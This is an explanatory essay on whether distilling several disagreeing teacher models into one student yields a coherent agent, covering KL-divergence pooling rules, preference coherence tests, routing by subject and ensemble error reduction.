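# Whether distilling disagreeing models into one yields a more coherent agent

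## What does it mean to distil disagreeing models into one, and what would make the result coherent?

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to turn a large, slow system into one that costs less to run. A student can also have several teachers, with a rule that combines their outputs into one for the student to copy. The teachers and the rule form a composite.

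The choice of rule matters mainly where the teachers disagree. The student must still produce an output in those cases, and what sort of agent results is an open question. The student might act on one settled set of preferences, follow different teachers on different inputs, or pick up tendencies that none of them had.

### How distillation works

A neural network that classifies images or writes text gives a probability to every possible answer. A digit recogniser does this for the ten digits, and a language model for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities make up the output distribution. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, z_i for each option i, and then converts the scores with a formula known as the softmax:

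q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned. When T is near zero, it always gives its most probable option, and high values of T flatten the distribution.

In distillation, teacher and student process the same input, and an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to shrink the difference between their distributions. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, measure that difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

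KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i (log p_i − log q_i)

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. It equals zero only when the two match. Beyer and colleagues treat the task as matching two functions: the student should give the teacher's output on as many inputs as possible, even on artificial images that blend two photographs. The loss depends on outputs alone. It contains no term for the teacher's reasons or goals, and a student that reached the same outputs by another route would score just as well.

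Distillation began as a way to save computation. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of many models, usually gives better results than any one of them, but someone has to store and run them all. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles into smaller, faster models, with devices as limited as hearing aids in mind. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the approach and named it distillation. They trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A single network classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, the averaged predictions of all ten reached 61.1%, and one student of the same size as a single network, distilled from those averaged predictions, reached 60.8%.

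Part of the method's strength comes from the small probabilities that a teacher assigns to wrong answers. Hinton and colleagues point out that a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that this mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A student that copies the whole distribution learns this too. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used for distillation. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A student can therefore learn its teachers' behaviour on inputs that its distillation data never covered, which matters when the teachers have disagreements that those data don't show.

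Distilling models into one is different from averaging their weights. *Deep Model Fusion* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) surveys both weight averaging and methods that combine models' outputs. A composite, as the term is used here, combines outputs, so its members can have quite different architectures.

### Kinds of composite

Four kinds of composite recur in the literature:

- Averaged outputs: Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides, average a model that gives three options 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 with one that gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and get 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.
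- Routing by subject: in *Open-MOPD* (2026), a mathematics teacher supervises mathematics problems, a code teacher supervises programming, and a third teacher supervises instruction-following.
- A vote or debate: several models each propose the next token and the most common proposal wins, or they argue first and the student learns from the outcome.
- A teacher drawn at random for each episode: a coin flip decides which of two teachers will score the student's whole attempt at a task.

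AI developers already use and combine some of these training methods. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student model with two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic work and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The subject of a task normally determines which teacher scores the student's attempts. For instruction-following, long documents and a few other task families, each teacher has a 50% chance of scoring any given attempt.

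Whether the teachers are combined at each token or across episodes may matter as much as the rule for combining them. Averaging mixes the teachers at every token, so a sampled text can begin as one teacher would and continue as the other would. If one teacher is drawn at random for each episode, that teacher supervises the whole attempt, but the student's input does not indicate which teacher was drawn.

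Models can also vote on each token. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, train several text generators on random resamples of the same demonstrations and let the majority choose each token. With N generators, each token takes N times as much computation, but they show that one generator can learn to replace all N.

Debate is different because the teachers can change their positions before the student learns anything. In *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the teachers read one another's answers over several rounds, and each then reports a confidence between 0 and 100. They then score the student's tokens given the debate transcript, with more weight on the more confident teachers. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mostly used five copies of one model as debaters and trained students on the resulting reasoning.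 The students improved on a single model by 4.8% on average and came close to the performance of the full debate. Debate may remove some of the disagreement before distillation starts, in which case the student's apparent unity comes partly from the debate.

### What teachers can disagree about

Two teachers with the same target can give different answers because one of them made an error. Ensembles exploit this kind of disagreement. The *Dark knowledge* slides recommend making the members as different as possible, through different starting weights, architectures or subsets of the data, so that their errors are less correlated.

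Other differences persist no matter how often one asks. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, commonly traces a choice to what the agent believes and what it desires or values (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). Suppose one adviser recommends an umbrella and another does not. They may both want to stay dry but have different beliefs about the rain, or they may expect the same rain but one of them cares more about travelling light. A weather report could settle the first disagreement but not the second.

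The same distinction appears in tests of language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) had models compare the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes, where a correct answer exists, and also compare jokes and choose whom a runaway car should hit. Teachers that disagree about half-lives have different beliefs or have made an error, whereas disagreement about the car may well reflect different values. The teachers in *Imprinting* (2026) come closer to differing in goals. They include one that accepts harmful requests and one that avoids them, although both can answer the same science questions correctly.

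The effect of combining models that disagree may depend on whether the disagreement comes from independent errors, beliefs or goals. Independent errors can cancel out when averaged. Averaged beliefs may be closer to the truth or further from it, depending on which teacher was right and how confident each was. Goals have no correct value for an average to approach, and a position halfway between two goals may be unacceptable under either one.

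Probabilities alone are not enough to tell which kind is present. *Open-MOPD* scored every token the student wrote with all three teachers and measured the gap between the highest and lowest log-probability. The gaps were well below the threshold for conflict, at which one teacher gives a token about 2.7 times the probability that another does. Teachers for different subjects may therefore agree on most of what the student writes. A low average gap is weaker evidence about goals, since teachers could agree on hundreds of tokens of explanation and differ only on the final "yes" or "no".

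### What coherence means

An experimenter treats a model's preferences as patterns in its choices and makes no claim about what goes on inside the model. A set of preferences is complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if preferences are nothing more than choices, completeness holds automatically wherever the agent has to choose. A test that forces a model to pick one of two options can therefore reveal failures of transitivity but hardly any failures of completeness.

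The standard argument against intransitive preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent has A and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It trades A for B, then B for C, and then pays a small sum to trade C for A. It now has A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

A model can be coherent in three senses. Run-to-run consistency means giving the same answer when asked the same question again. Preference coherence means making choices that fit a single ranking, without cycles. Unity across contexts means acting on the same preferences whatever the subject, wording or setting.

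A model can have one of these properties without another. Suppose a model chooses between tea, coffee and juice, two at a time, and always picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. It has perfect run-to-run consistency, but no ranking fits its choices. Almost any model becomes this consistent when the temperature is set near zero, so such consistency is weak evidence of coherence. Now suppose a model ranks tea above coffee above juice but picks the higher-ranked drink only six times in ten. It often contradicts itself, but a single ranking still describes its preferences. Such a model would meet the looser of two standards in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which requires choices to follow one transitive order only half of the time, but not the stricter one, which requires nine times in ten. Finally, a model could rank tea above coffee above juice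 in English and reverse that order in French. Its choices would be consistent and free of cycles within each language but would have no unity across the two.

Unity is the hardest of these to define because it requires deciding which differences between contexts should matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty, and so may end up with cyclic preferences. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with this. Others, including John Broome, reply that if the comparison really changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of the car should include that fact. With enough redescription, however, any behaviour would count as coherent, because even tea offered in English could be treated as a different option from tea offered in French. A useful test of unity therefore varies things that ought to be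 irrelevant, such as the order of the options or wording that doesn't affect the meaning.

Ordinary language models are not fully coherent, so they are the baseline for judging a student distilled from several teachers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. They measured coherence by the chance that three options picked at random form a cycle, and found that cycles become rarer as models become more capable. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models on series of seven graded options and found a clear upward trend in 77.2% of the blocks tested, but a strict order held only 59.5% of the time on average. A few cycles in a student's preferences are therefore weak evidence about its teachers.

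### Three rival predictions

One prediction is that the student unifies its preferences, so that a single ranking accounts for its choices across subjects and wordings, including on new questions where its teachers disagree. Its choices would form no more cycles than those of a comparable student with one teacher. The ranking could be one teacher's or a compromise between the teachers.

The rival view is that the student's preferences change with the input. Its choices would match one teacher's ranking in some contexts and another's elsewhere, and an observer who knew the context could predict which teacher it would match. If the teacher it matched also varied between runs of the same prompt, run-to-run consistency would fall.

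A statistical test can help separate these two. Let p_ij be the share of repeated trials in which a model chooses i over j. If its choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, then whenever p_ij and p_jk are both at least one half, p_ik must be at least as large as the larger of them. Chawla and colleagues applied this test to seven models and found that nearly all of them violated it too often for a single noisy ranking to explain their choices. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. The violations persisted when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed, so changes in them cannot be the whole cause.

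A mixture of several rankings, each free of cycles, often predicted the models' choices better. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one, for Google's Gemma 4 31B, to almost five, for DeepSeek-R1 14B. These models were tested as released, and none was known to have been distilled from a panel of disagreeing teachers. If a distilled student's choices fit several rankings well, that would favour the second prediction only if those rankings resembled its teachers' rankings.

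The remaining prediction is that the student acquires a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, that no teacher has. The clearest sign would be a question on which every teacher makes the same choice and the student reliably makes another. A stable cycle in the student's choices would also count if no teacher's choices contain one. But a single ranking can still fit a student that has a new disposition. If one teacher ranks tea first, coffee second and juice third, and the other ranks them in reverse, a student that always puts coffee first is coherent but resembles neither teacher. An experiment has to check separately whether one ranking fits the student and whether any teacher shares it.

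It also has to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a student too small to copy its teachers or one that kept habits from its earlier training. *Imprinting* offers a design that could be adapted for a composite. Its teachers answered science and mathematics questions, and the experimenters kept only questions that every teacher variant had answered correctly at least once. They then built a separate training set from each of three teachers' correct answers, with identical questions and no harmful requests, so that a later difference between the students could be traced to the teacher. Adapting this would mean training a separate student on each teacher alone and another on the combination, all from the same starting weights. A tendency would count as new if it appeared only in the student trained on the combination.

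## What combination of its teachers does the student copy?

A student can in principle match one teacher exactly, but it can't match two teachers that disagree about the same input. Training instead pushes it towards the distribution with the smallest total error across both teachers. That distribution depends on how the loss measures error.

### Two directions of divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, written KL(P‖Q), is the average of log [P(o) / Q(o)] over options o drawn from P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat in log-probability is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

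The two directions of KL divergence give different values because the first distribution determines how much each option counts. KL(teacher‖student) is large when the student gives very little probability to something the teacher often does, and KL(student‖teacher) is large when the teacher gives very little probability to something the student often does.

Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, link the two directions of divergence to two ways of training. A student that learns from text its teachers wrote minimises the divergence from teacher to student. In on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teachers score it, developers usually minimise the divergence from student to teacher. *Micius-Flash* (2026) is one exception, because its student learns from text it wrote itself but minimises the divergence from teacher to student.

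### Deriving the two pooling rules

Let P_1, …, P_n be the teachers' distributions for one input, with weights β_i that add up to one, and let Q be the student's. Write M for the arithmetic mean of the teachers, M(o) = Σ_i β_i P_i(o). The summed divergence from the teachers to the student then splits into two parts:

Σ_i β_i KL(P_i‖Q) = Σ_i β_i KL(P_i‖M) + KL(M‖Q)

The student can't change the first part, which measures how much the teachers disagree. The second part is zero only when Q = M, so the best student is the arithmetic mean.

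For the opposite direction, write G for the normalised geometric mean:

G(o) = (1/Z) Π_i P_i(o)^β_i, with Z = Σ_o Π_i P_i(o)^β_i

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The summed divergence from the student to the teachers is

Σ_i β_i KL(Q‖P_i) = KL(Q‖G) − log Z

Z doesn't depend on the student, so the minimum is at Q = G.

Arithmetic and geometric pooling are both older than distillation. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) traces arithmetic pooling to 1961 work on combining expert opinions, and notes that machine-learning researchers often call geometric pooling a product of experts.

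Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, prove both results for two teachers with equal weights and use them to show that one teacher can raise an option's probability on its own. Suppose one teacher multiplies an option's probability by 1 + δ compared with a base model, while the other leaves it unchanged. Arithmetic pooling multiplies the base probability by 1 + δ/2, and geometric pooling multiplies it by at least √(1 + δ). If the first teacher makes an option four times as likely, the student makes it 2.5 times as likely under arithmetic pooling and at least twice as likely under geometric pooling. The unchanged teacher cannot block the increase under either rule. Blocking it would require a different kind of consensus rule.

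A penalty for moving away from the student's starting point can have the same effect as an extra teacher. Di and colleagues treat the original student as one more teacher, so even distillation from a single outside model combines two distributions.

Suppose the developer instead averages the teachers first and then minimises KL(Q‖M), the divergence from the student Q to that average M. The minimum is at Q = M, provided the student can represent M. The result is therefore the arithmetic mean rather than a geometric pool, even though the student comes first here too. A student that can't represent M may settle on one of its modes, or separate peaks. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, considers the extreme case where the mixture's components don't overlap and the student has to equal one of them. The divergence from component i to the mixture is then −log π_i, where π_i is the component's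 weight. The student therefore copies the component with the largest weight, and the loss has no separate penalty for leaving out the others.

Training can also fail to reach the ideal minimum. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) notes that models trained with the student-first divergence often cover only a few modes even when they could represent more. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) traces such a collapse in one task to the learning process rather than the model's capacity. For a choice between a few tokens, however, limited capacity is a weak reason to expect the student to copy only one teacher, because a language model's output layer can give substantial probability to several tokens at once.

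### A choice between three options

Two teachers with equal weights choose between X, Y and Z:

| Option | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Arithmetic pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

For geometric pooling, X and Z each have a raw score of about 0.187, the square root of 0.70 × 0.05, and Y has a raw score of 0.25. Dividing each score by their total, 0.624, gives the last column.

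Y is the least likely option under arithmetic pooling but the most likely under geometric pooling, although it is neither teacher's first choice. This is because one teacher nearly rules out X and the other nearly rules out Z, and a very low probability lowers a geometric mean much more than an arithmetic one.

Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens the difference. Suppose Teacher 1 has a weight of 0.6 and Teacher 2 a weight of 0.4. At a temperature near zero, the student that copies the arithmetic pool always chooses X, and the student that copies the geometric pool always chooses Y.

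Geometric pooling gives confident teachers more influence than arithmetic pooling does. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) combines a forecast of 0.001 and 0.999 with an undecided forecast of 0.5 and 0.5. The geometric result is about 0.03 and 0.97, while the arithmetic result would be about 0.25 and 0.75. The extra influence helps when the confident teacher is right. Di and colleagues consider an expert with a weight of 0.9, combined with teachers that spread their probability evenly over ten responses. If the expert gives the correct response a probability above about 0.76, geometric pooling makes that response more likely than arithmetic pooling does.

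The same sensitivity can do harm. Di and colleagues also prove that under geometric pooling, a teacher with a small weight can push the probability of the correct response arbitrarily close to zero, whereas arithmetic pooling always preserves the expert's weighted share. But this takes extreme probabilities. With ten responses, an expert that is 99% confident and a misleading teacher with a weight of 0.1, the misleading teacher must give the correct response a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ to bring its pooled probability down to one half. That is hardly plausible for a single token, but probabilities multiply over a text, and sixty tokens at one half each also give about 10⁻¹⁸.

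### Average utility or a random dictator

The two rules lead to different kinds of agent if the teachers' probabilities express preferences. Suppose teacher i gives each option a utility u_i(o) and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(u_i(o)). This is the softmax formula with utilities in place of logits. The log-probability of an option is then its utility minus a constant, and geometric pooling gives

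G(o) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i u_i(o))

The resulting agent has the same form as its teachers, and its utility is the weighted average of theirs. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) derives this result and compares it to welfare economics, which often uses weighted sums of people's utilities.

Arithmetic pooling instead gives a random dictator, because drawing from the average of two distributions is the same as tossing a coin to pick a teacher and then sampling from that teacher's distribution. In the example, the student follows each teacher half the time.

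For a single set of options, this difference is partly a matter of description, since any distribution without zeros fits the softmax formula if its log-probabilities count as utilities. It becomes more than that when the options change. If Z is removed from the example and the utilities stay the same, Teacher 1 picks X about 74% of the time and Teacher 2 about 17%. The random dictator then picks X about 45% of the time, less often than Y, although it picked X more often than Y when Z was available. No fixed set of utilities can produce both results. Under geometric pooling, the odds of X against Y stay at about three to four with or without Z, and there are no preference cycles because one utility function governs every choice.

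This is the clearest mathematical case for expecting a unified student, but it rests on several assumptions.

One assumption is that the teachers' utilities are on comparable scales. If Teacher 1's utilities were twice as far apart, with every teacher's ranking unchanged, Teacher 1 would choose X about 88% of the time on its own. The geometric pool would become about 0.48, 0.39 and 0.13, with X in the lead instead of Y.

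Real teachers do differ in this way. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far three specialised teachers had moved from their shared starting model. On mathematics prompts, the code teacher's next-token preferences had moved further on average than the mathematics teacher's (6.33 against 4.08). The paper shows that, under idealised assumptions, this distance equals the spread of a teacher's utilities divided by the strength of the penalty that kept it close to the starting model. A teacher trained under a weaker penalty would therefore count for more in a geometric pool, even if its utilities were no more spread out. The paper's method corrects for this by dividing each teacher's distance by its usual size.

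Another assumption is that the teachers have the same beliefs. Suppose one teacher thinks a medicine has a 90% chance of working and values a cure at 10, and another gives it a 10% chance and values a cure at 2. Their expected utilities are 9 and 0.2, which average 4.6. An agent with their average belief (50%) and average value (6) would have an expected utility of 3. The pooled student has the average of the teachers' expected utilities for each action, which may not match any sensible combination of their beliefs and values. If the teachers agree on the chance of a cure, the two calculations give the same answer.

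The result also covers only a single choice, while a text is a long series of choices. Di and colleagues show that the same two means are the targets for complete responses, but the next-token probabilities are more complicated. Under arithmetic pooling, weight shifts towards the teacher that was more likely to have written the text so far. If X in the example is the first token of a longer response, Teacher 1's weight rises from 50% to about 93% once X appears. Teacher 1 then usually remains the dictator for the rest of the response. A loss that averages the teachers with fixed weights at every token doesn't shift weight this way.

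Under geometric pooling of whole responses, a token's probability also depends on how many reasonably likely continuations follow it. Di and colleagues give an example with a two-token vocabulary, in which an expert has a weight of 0.9 and starts with the correct token 99% of the time. After the correct token, the expert nearly always continues in the same way. After the wrong one, it spreads its probability evenly over all continuations. The other teacher always gives both tokens equal probability. When responses are one token long, the pool picks the correct token about 98% of the time. At forty tokens, it starts correctly only about 85% of the time, and from 68 tokens onwards it is more likely to start with the wrong token, because so many moderately likely responses begin with it. The pool still ranks complete responses in the same order as the expert. Arithmetic pooling starts correctly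 94% of the time at any length.

Many training methods compare the student with its teachers one token at a time. If training doesn't account for how each token affects later ones, the target is the geometric mean of the teachers' next-token distributions, without the adjustment for continuations. The student then averages the teachers' utilities for next tokens, which can differ from averaging their utilities for finished texts or the consequences of those texts.

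### Do the teachers gain from being combined?

An agent with the average utility may still be a poor bargain for every teacher. Lee and colleagues define a member's welfare from an outcome as the log-probability the member itself gives to that outcome. The member's gain from a composite P is

Δ_i = Σ_o P(o) log P_i(o) − Σ_o P_i(o) log P_i(o)

This is the member's expected welfare when the composite chooses, minus its expected welfare when it chooses alone.

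Arithmetic pooling of differing members provably always leaves at least one of them worse off. The weighted sum of the members' gains equals their average entropy (how spread out their distributions are), minus the entropy of the pool, minus the average divergence from the pool to the members. A mixture of different distributions always has more entropy than its members have on average, so the sum is negative and at least one member's gain must be negative.

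With only two possible outcomes, geometric pooling can't benefit both of two differing members either. If member i gives the first outcome a probability x_i and the pool gives it x, the gain is

Δ_i = (x − x_i) log [x_i / (1 − x_i)]

The pool's probability always lies between those of the two members. If both favour the same outcome, the less confident member gains and the more confident one loses. For example, if the members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the pool assigns about 0.79, so the first member loses 0.25 nats and the second gains 0.08. If the members favour different outcomes, both lose.

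With three or more outcomes, geometric pooling can sometimes benefit every member. Lee and colleagues construct members that agree on one very likely outcome but differ on which of the others is second most likely, such as two members with probabilities (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.1). The pool gives the likely outcome a probability of about 0.98, and each member gains about 0.13 nats. But they also prove that some groups are incompatible, meaning that at least one member loses whatever the weights.

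In the X, Y, Z example, each teacher loses about 0.81 nats under geometric pooling and about 0.86 under arithmetic pooling. By this measure, geometric pooling is slightly better for both teachers, but each would do better choosing alone. Teachers with strongly opposed favourites are the interesting case for distillation, and the example shows that combining them can produce a single, well-defined utility function while leaving every teacher worse off than if it had chosen alone.

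These theorems depend on treating log-probability as welfare. Lee and colleagues justify this on the grounds that language models are trained to maximise the log-probability of the text in their data. But that objective averages over data from outside the model, whereas Δ_i averages over outcomes that the composite itself produces. Oddly, this means Teacher 1 would gain about 0.39 nats by always choosing X, without any partner. Much of the gain in the three-outcome construction comes from the same effect, because pooling makes the choice of a shared favourite more certain.

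A high probability can also reflect a belief or a habit of wording. A model that gives rain a probability of 0.9 need not prefer rain. The results change when welfare does not follow probability. In another of Lee and colleagues' constructions, the members are nearly certain of one outcome but value a different one, and geometric pooling can benefit everyone even with two outcomes. The measure is better justified if the teachers choose by the softmax formula, because log-probability then equals utility up to a constant. The constant cancels, so Δ_i is exactly the change in expected utility.

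Lee and colleagues focus mainly on components inside a single network and connect mutual benefit with the stability of the whole. That connection is weaker for distillation, because a teacher can't withdraw from a student that has already learned from it. A negative Δ_i alone is therefore no reason to expect the student to become unstable.

### Routing

Developers who combine specialised teachers often avoid pooling them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *MOPD* (2026) both minimise the divergence from the student to the one teacher that matches the prompt's subject. Micius-Flash has four specialised teachers and uses the opposite direction, but still uses only one teacher for each response. With one teacher per input, both directions have the same ideal target, because either divergence is zero when the student matches that teacher.

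Sun and colleagues treat routing as a special case of a weighted sum, in which the matching teacher has a weight of one and all others have zero. In their experiments, routing worked better than equal weights for teachers with different skills. A three-billion-parameter student started with an average score of 24.89 on mathematics, code and instruction-following. Routing raised the score to 30.18, close to the 30.52 that the three teachers averaged when each was tested on its own subject. Giving all three teachers equal weight on every token, which amounts to geometric pooling, raised it only to 27.95. These teachers differed mainly in competence, so the result is weak evidence about teachers with different goals.

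The paper's own method lies between routing and equal weights. It sets new weights at every token and favours teachers that have moved unusually far from the shared starting model. In one response, the mathematics teacher had the most weight around the numbers in a calculation, and the instruction-following teacher had the most in the final explanation and formatting. The student reached 30.04 without subject labels.

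Under routing, even when teachers never supervise the same input, their supervision still interacts because it changes the same student weights. *P²-MOPD* (2026) computes a separate gradient for each subject, giving the direction in which to adjust the weights, and these gradients add up to the update for the whole batch. An adjustment that moves the student closer to the code teacher may move it away from the mathematics teacher. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that a student may be able to match each teacher on its own subject but not all of them at once, although one method in its experiments recovered most of the teachers' gains in a single student. To limit such conflicts, *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) has teachers from other subjects score the same text and uses their scores to alter the update before applying it.

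Routing therefore trains the student to match a different teacher in each subject, rather than averaging the teachers' utilities or picking a dictator at random. It provides no target for inputs outside those subjects. A request for a program that decides which patient gets a scarce organ might resemble the training prompts of both a code teacher and a safety teacher. If no such request appeared in training, the student's answer depends on how its shared weights generalise.

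## When does copying an ensemble remove its members' errors?

Combining teachers helps most when they share a goal but make different mistakes. Chess players, for example, all want to win but blunder in different positions. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model that only imitates such players can beat all of them. They define this "transcendence" as earning a higher average reward than the best teacher.

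### Low temperature as a vote

In their mathematical setting, one of k teachers, chosen at random, answers each input, so the ideal student matches the arithmetic pool. Expected reward is a linear function of the pooled probabilities, so at a temperature of one the student earns

R(student) = (1/k) Σ_i R(teacher i)

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the student can at most equal the best teacher.

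This ceiling applies only to arithmetic pooling. Suppose two teachers each give the correct answer a probability of 0.5, but one gives the two wrong answers 0.4 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Arithmetic pooling leaves the correct answer at 0.5, while geometric pooling raises it to about 0.56.

Lowering the temperature can also make the student more accurate than the best teacher. The arithmetic pool in this example gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and two wrong answers 0.25 each, so a student that copies it is right half the time at a temperature of one and always right near zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature beats the best teacher if and only if always choosing the pool's most probable answer does. Choosing that answer is equivalent to holding an election in which each teacher splits one vote among the options. The correct answer wins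 here because the teachers' errors are spread over different wrong answers.

Sampling at a low temperature makes shared errors worse. If the teachers on average give the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and one wrong answer 0.6, a student that matches this average is right 40% of the time at a temperature of one and almost never at a temperature near zero.

Copying even a single teacher can remove errors. The paper proves that a low-temperature student outperforms a teacher that usually answers correctly but sometimes picks at random. Unlike a human player, a model teacher can also be sampled at a lower temperature, so a fair comparison would sample the student and its teachers at the same temperature. Several teachers still help if they are reliable on different inputs, and the paper proves this for teachers that each answer correctly on one part of a subject and guess at random elsewhere.

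For the chess experiment, the researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games, excluding players above a chosen rating. The training data included moves and results but no ratings. Each model played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

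For the model trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average. Most of this gain came from large improvements in a few positions, as expected if the vote mainly prevents blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Consistent with this, they found that stronger players' moves varied less. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because they could measure variety only in positions that recur often and did not change it independently of skill.

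### Independent and shared errors

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated teacher a copy with random errors, and trained GPT-2 on text generated from the copies. With 100 teachers that each had only 20% of the facts right, the student answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about 20% at a temperature of one. The lower temperature helps because about 20 teachers agree on each true fact, while the others give many different false answers.

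Real teachers' errors are rarely this independent. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) notes that shared training data or similar architectures can make errors correlated, which weakens the benefit of averaging. If each of K teachers has error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / K

With ten teachers, 10% of the variance remains if their errors are uncorrelated, and 37% remains if the correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, adding more teachers cannot bring the remaining variance below 30%.

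A student can sometimes avoid a shared misconception by relying on the teachers that know better. Abreu and colleagues show that this requires teachers to supply more of the training data on subjects they know well. Each teacher's weight then depends on the input, as it does under routing. For two teachers a and b, the student can beat both only if

E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r_x is a teacher's reward on input x and g is its share of the training data for that input. Suppose two teachers are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% on the other's. Each averages 60% across both subjects, but a student that copies each teacher only on its own subject averages 90%, even at a temperature of one. The earlier ceiling doesn't apply because it assumed that every teacher was equally likely to answer every input.

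In the experiments, teachers that each knew 1% or 10% of the facts could produce a nearly perfect student if there were enough teachers and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The student could also sometimes combine two facts when no single teacher knew both. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that required this, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly.

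### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is random. They ask one model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is zero if the model always errs in the same way and one if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

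Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose one model answers every four-option question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. A second model is always right on 60% of the questions and repeats the same wrong answer every time it sees one of the others. If error is the squared distance from the correct answer, the first model has an error-incoherence of about 0.73 and the second has zero. Taking each model's most common answer over many attempts would bring the first close to 100% accuracy and leave the second at 60%.

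The paper's main version of the split uses KL divergence and takes the normalised geometric mean of the model's answers as the average. The variance is then the mean divergence from that average to the individual answers. It equals −log Z, the part of the loss that no student can remove under geometric pooling.

To test ensembling, the researchers collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They averaged the answer probabilities in groups of up to 32 and compared ten non-overlapping groups of each size. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias did not change. Theory predicts this for independent samples from one model, so the experiment mainly demonstrates a known result. Because all the answers came from the same model, averaging could not remove errors that the model made consistently.

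Combining different models might cancel some of their biases. However, Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable, which would limit this benefit.

They also found that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. Voting could help most in these longer tasks, but it is often impractical because an agent can't take an irreversible action 32 times and average the results. A student that learned to act like the ensemble would need only one attempt. The researchers did not test whether distillation can produce such a student.

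Error-incoherence is closest to a lack of run-to-run consistency, measured against a correct answer, so it says little about preference coherence.

### Does the student keep the gain?

Altabaa and colleagues prove that copying an ensemble can remove its members' errors, under strong assumptions. In their ensemble, members may make mistakes at different points in a text, so the majority can be right at every step even if individual members are not. They train the student on the ensemble's answers to new prompts. With high probability, the student's error rate is then at most five times the ensemble's, plus a term that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. A text counts as an error if even one token is wrong. The proof assumes that each prompt has one correct text and that a model of the student's type could produce it every time. Teachers with different goals may not agree on any such text.

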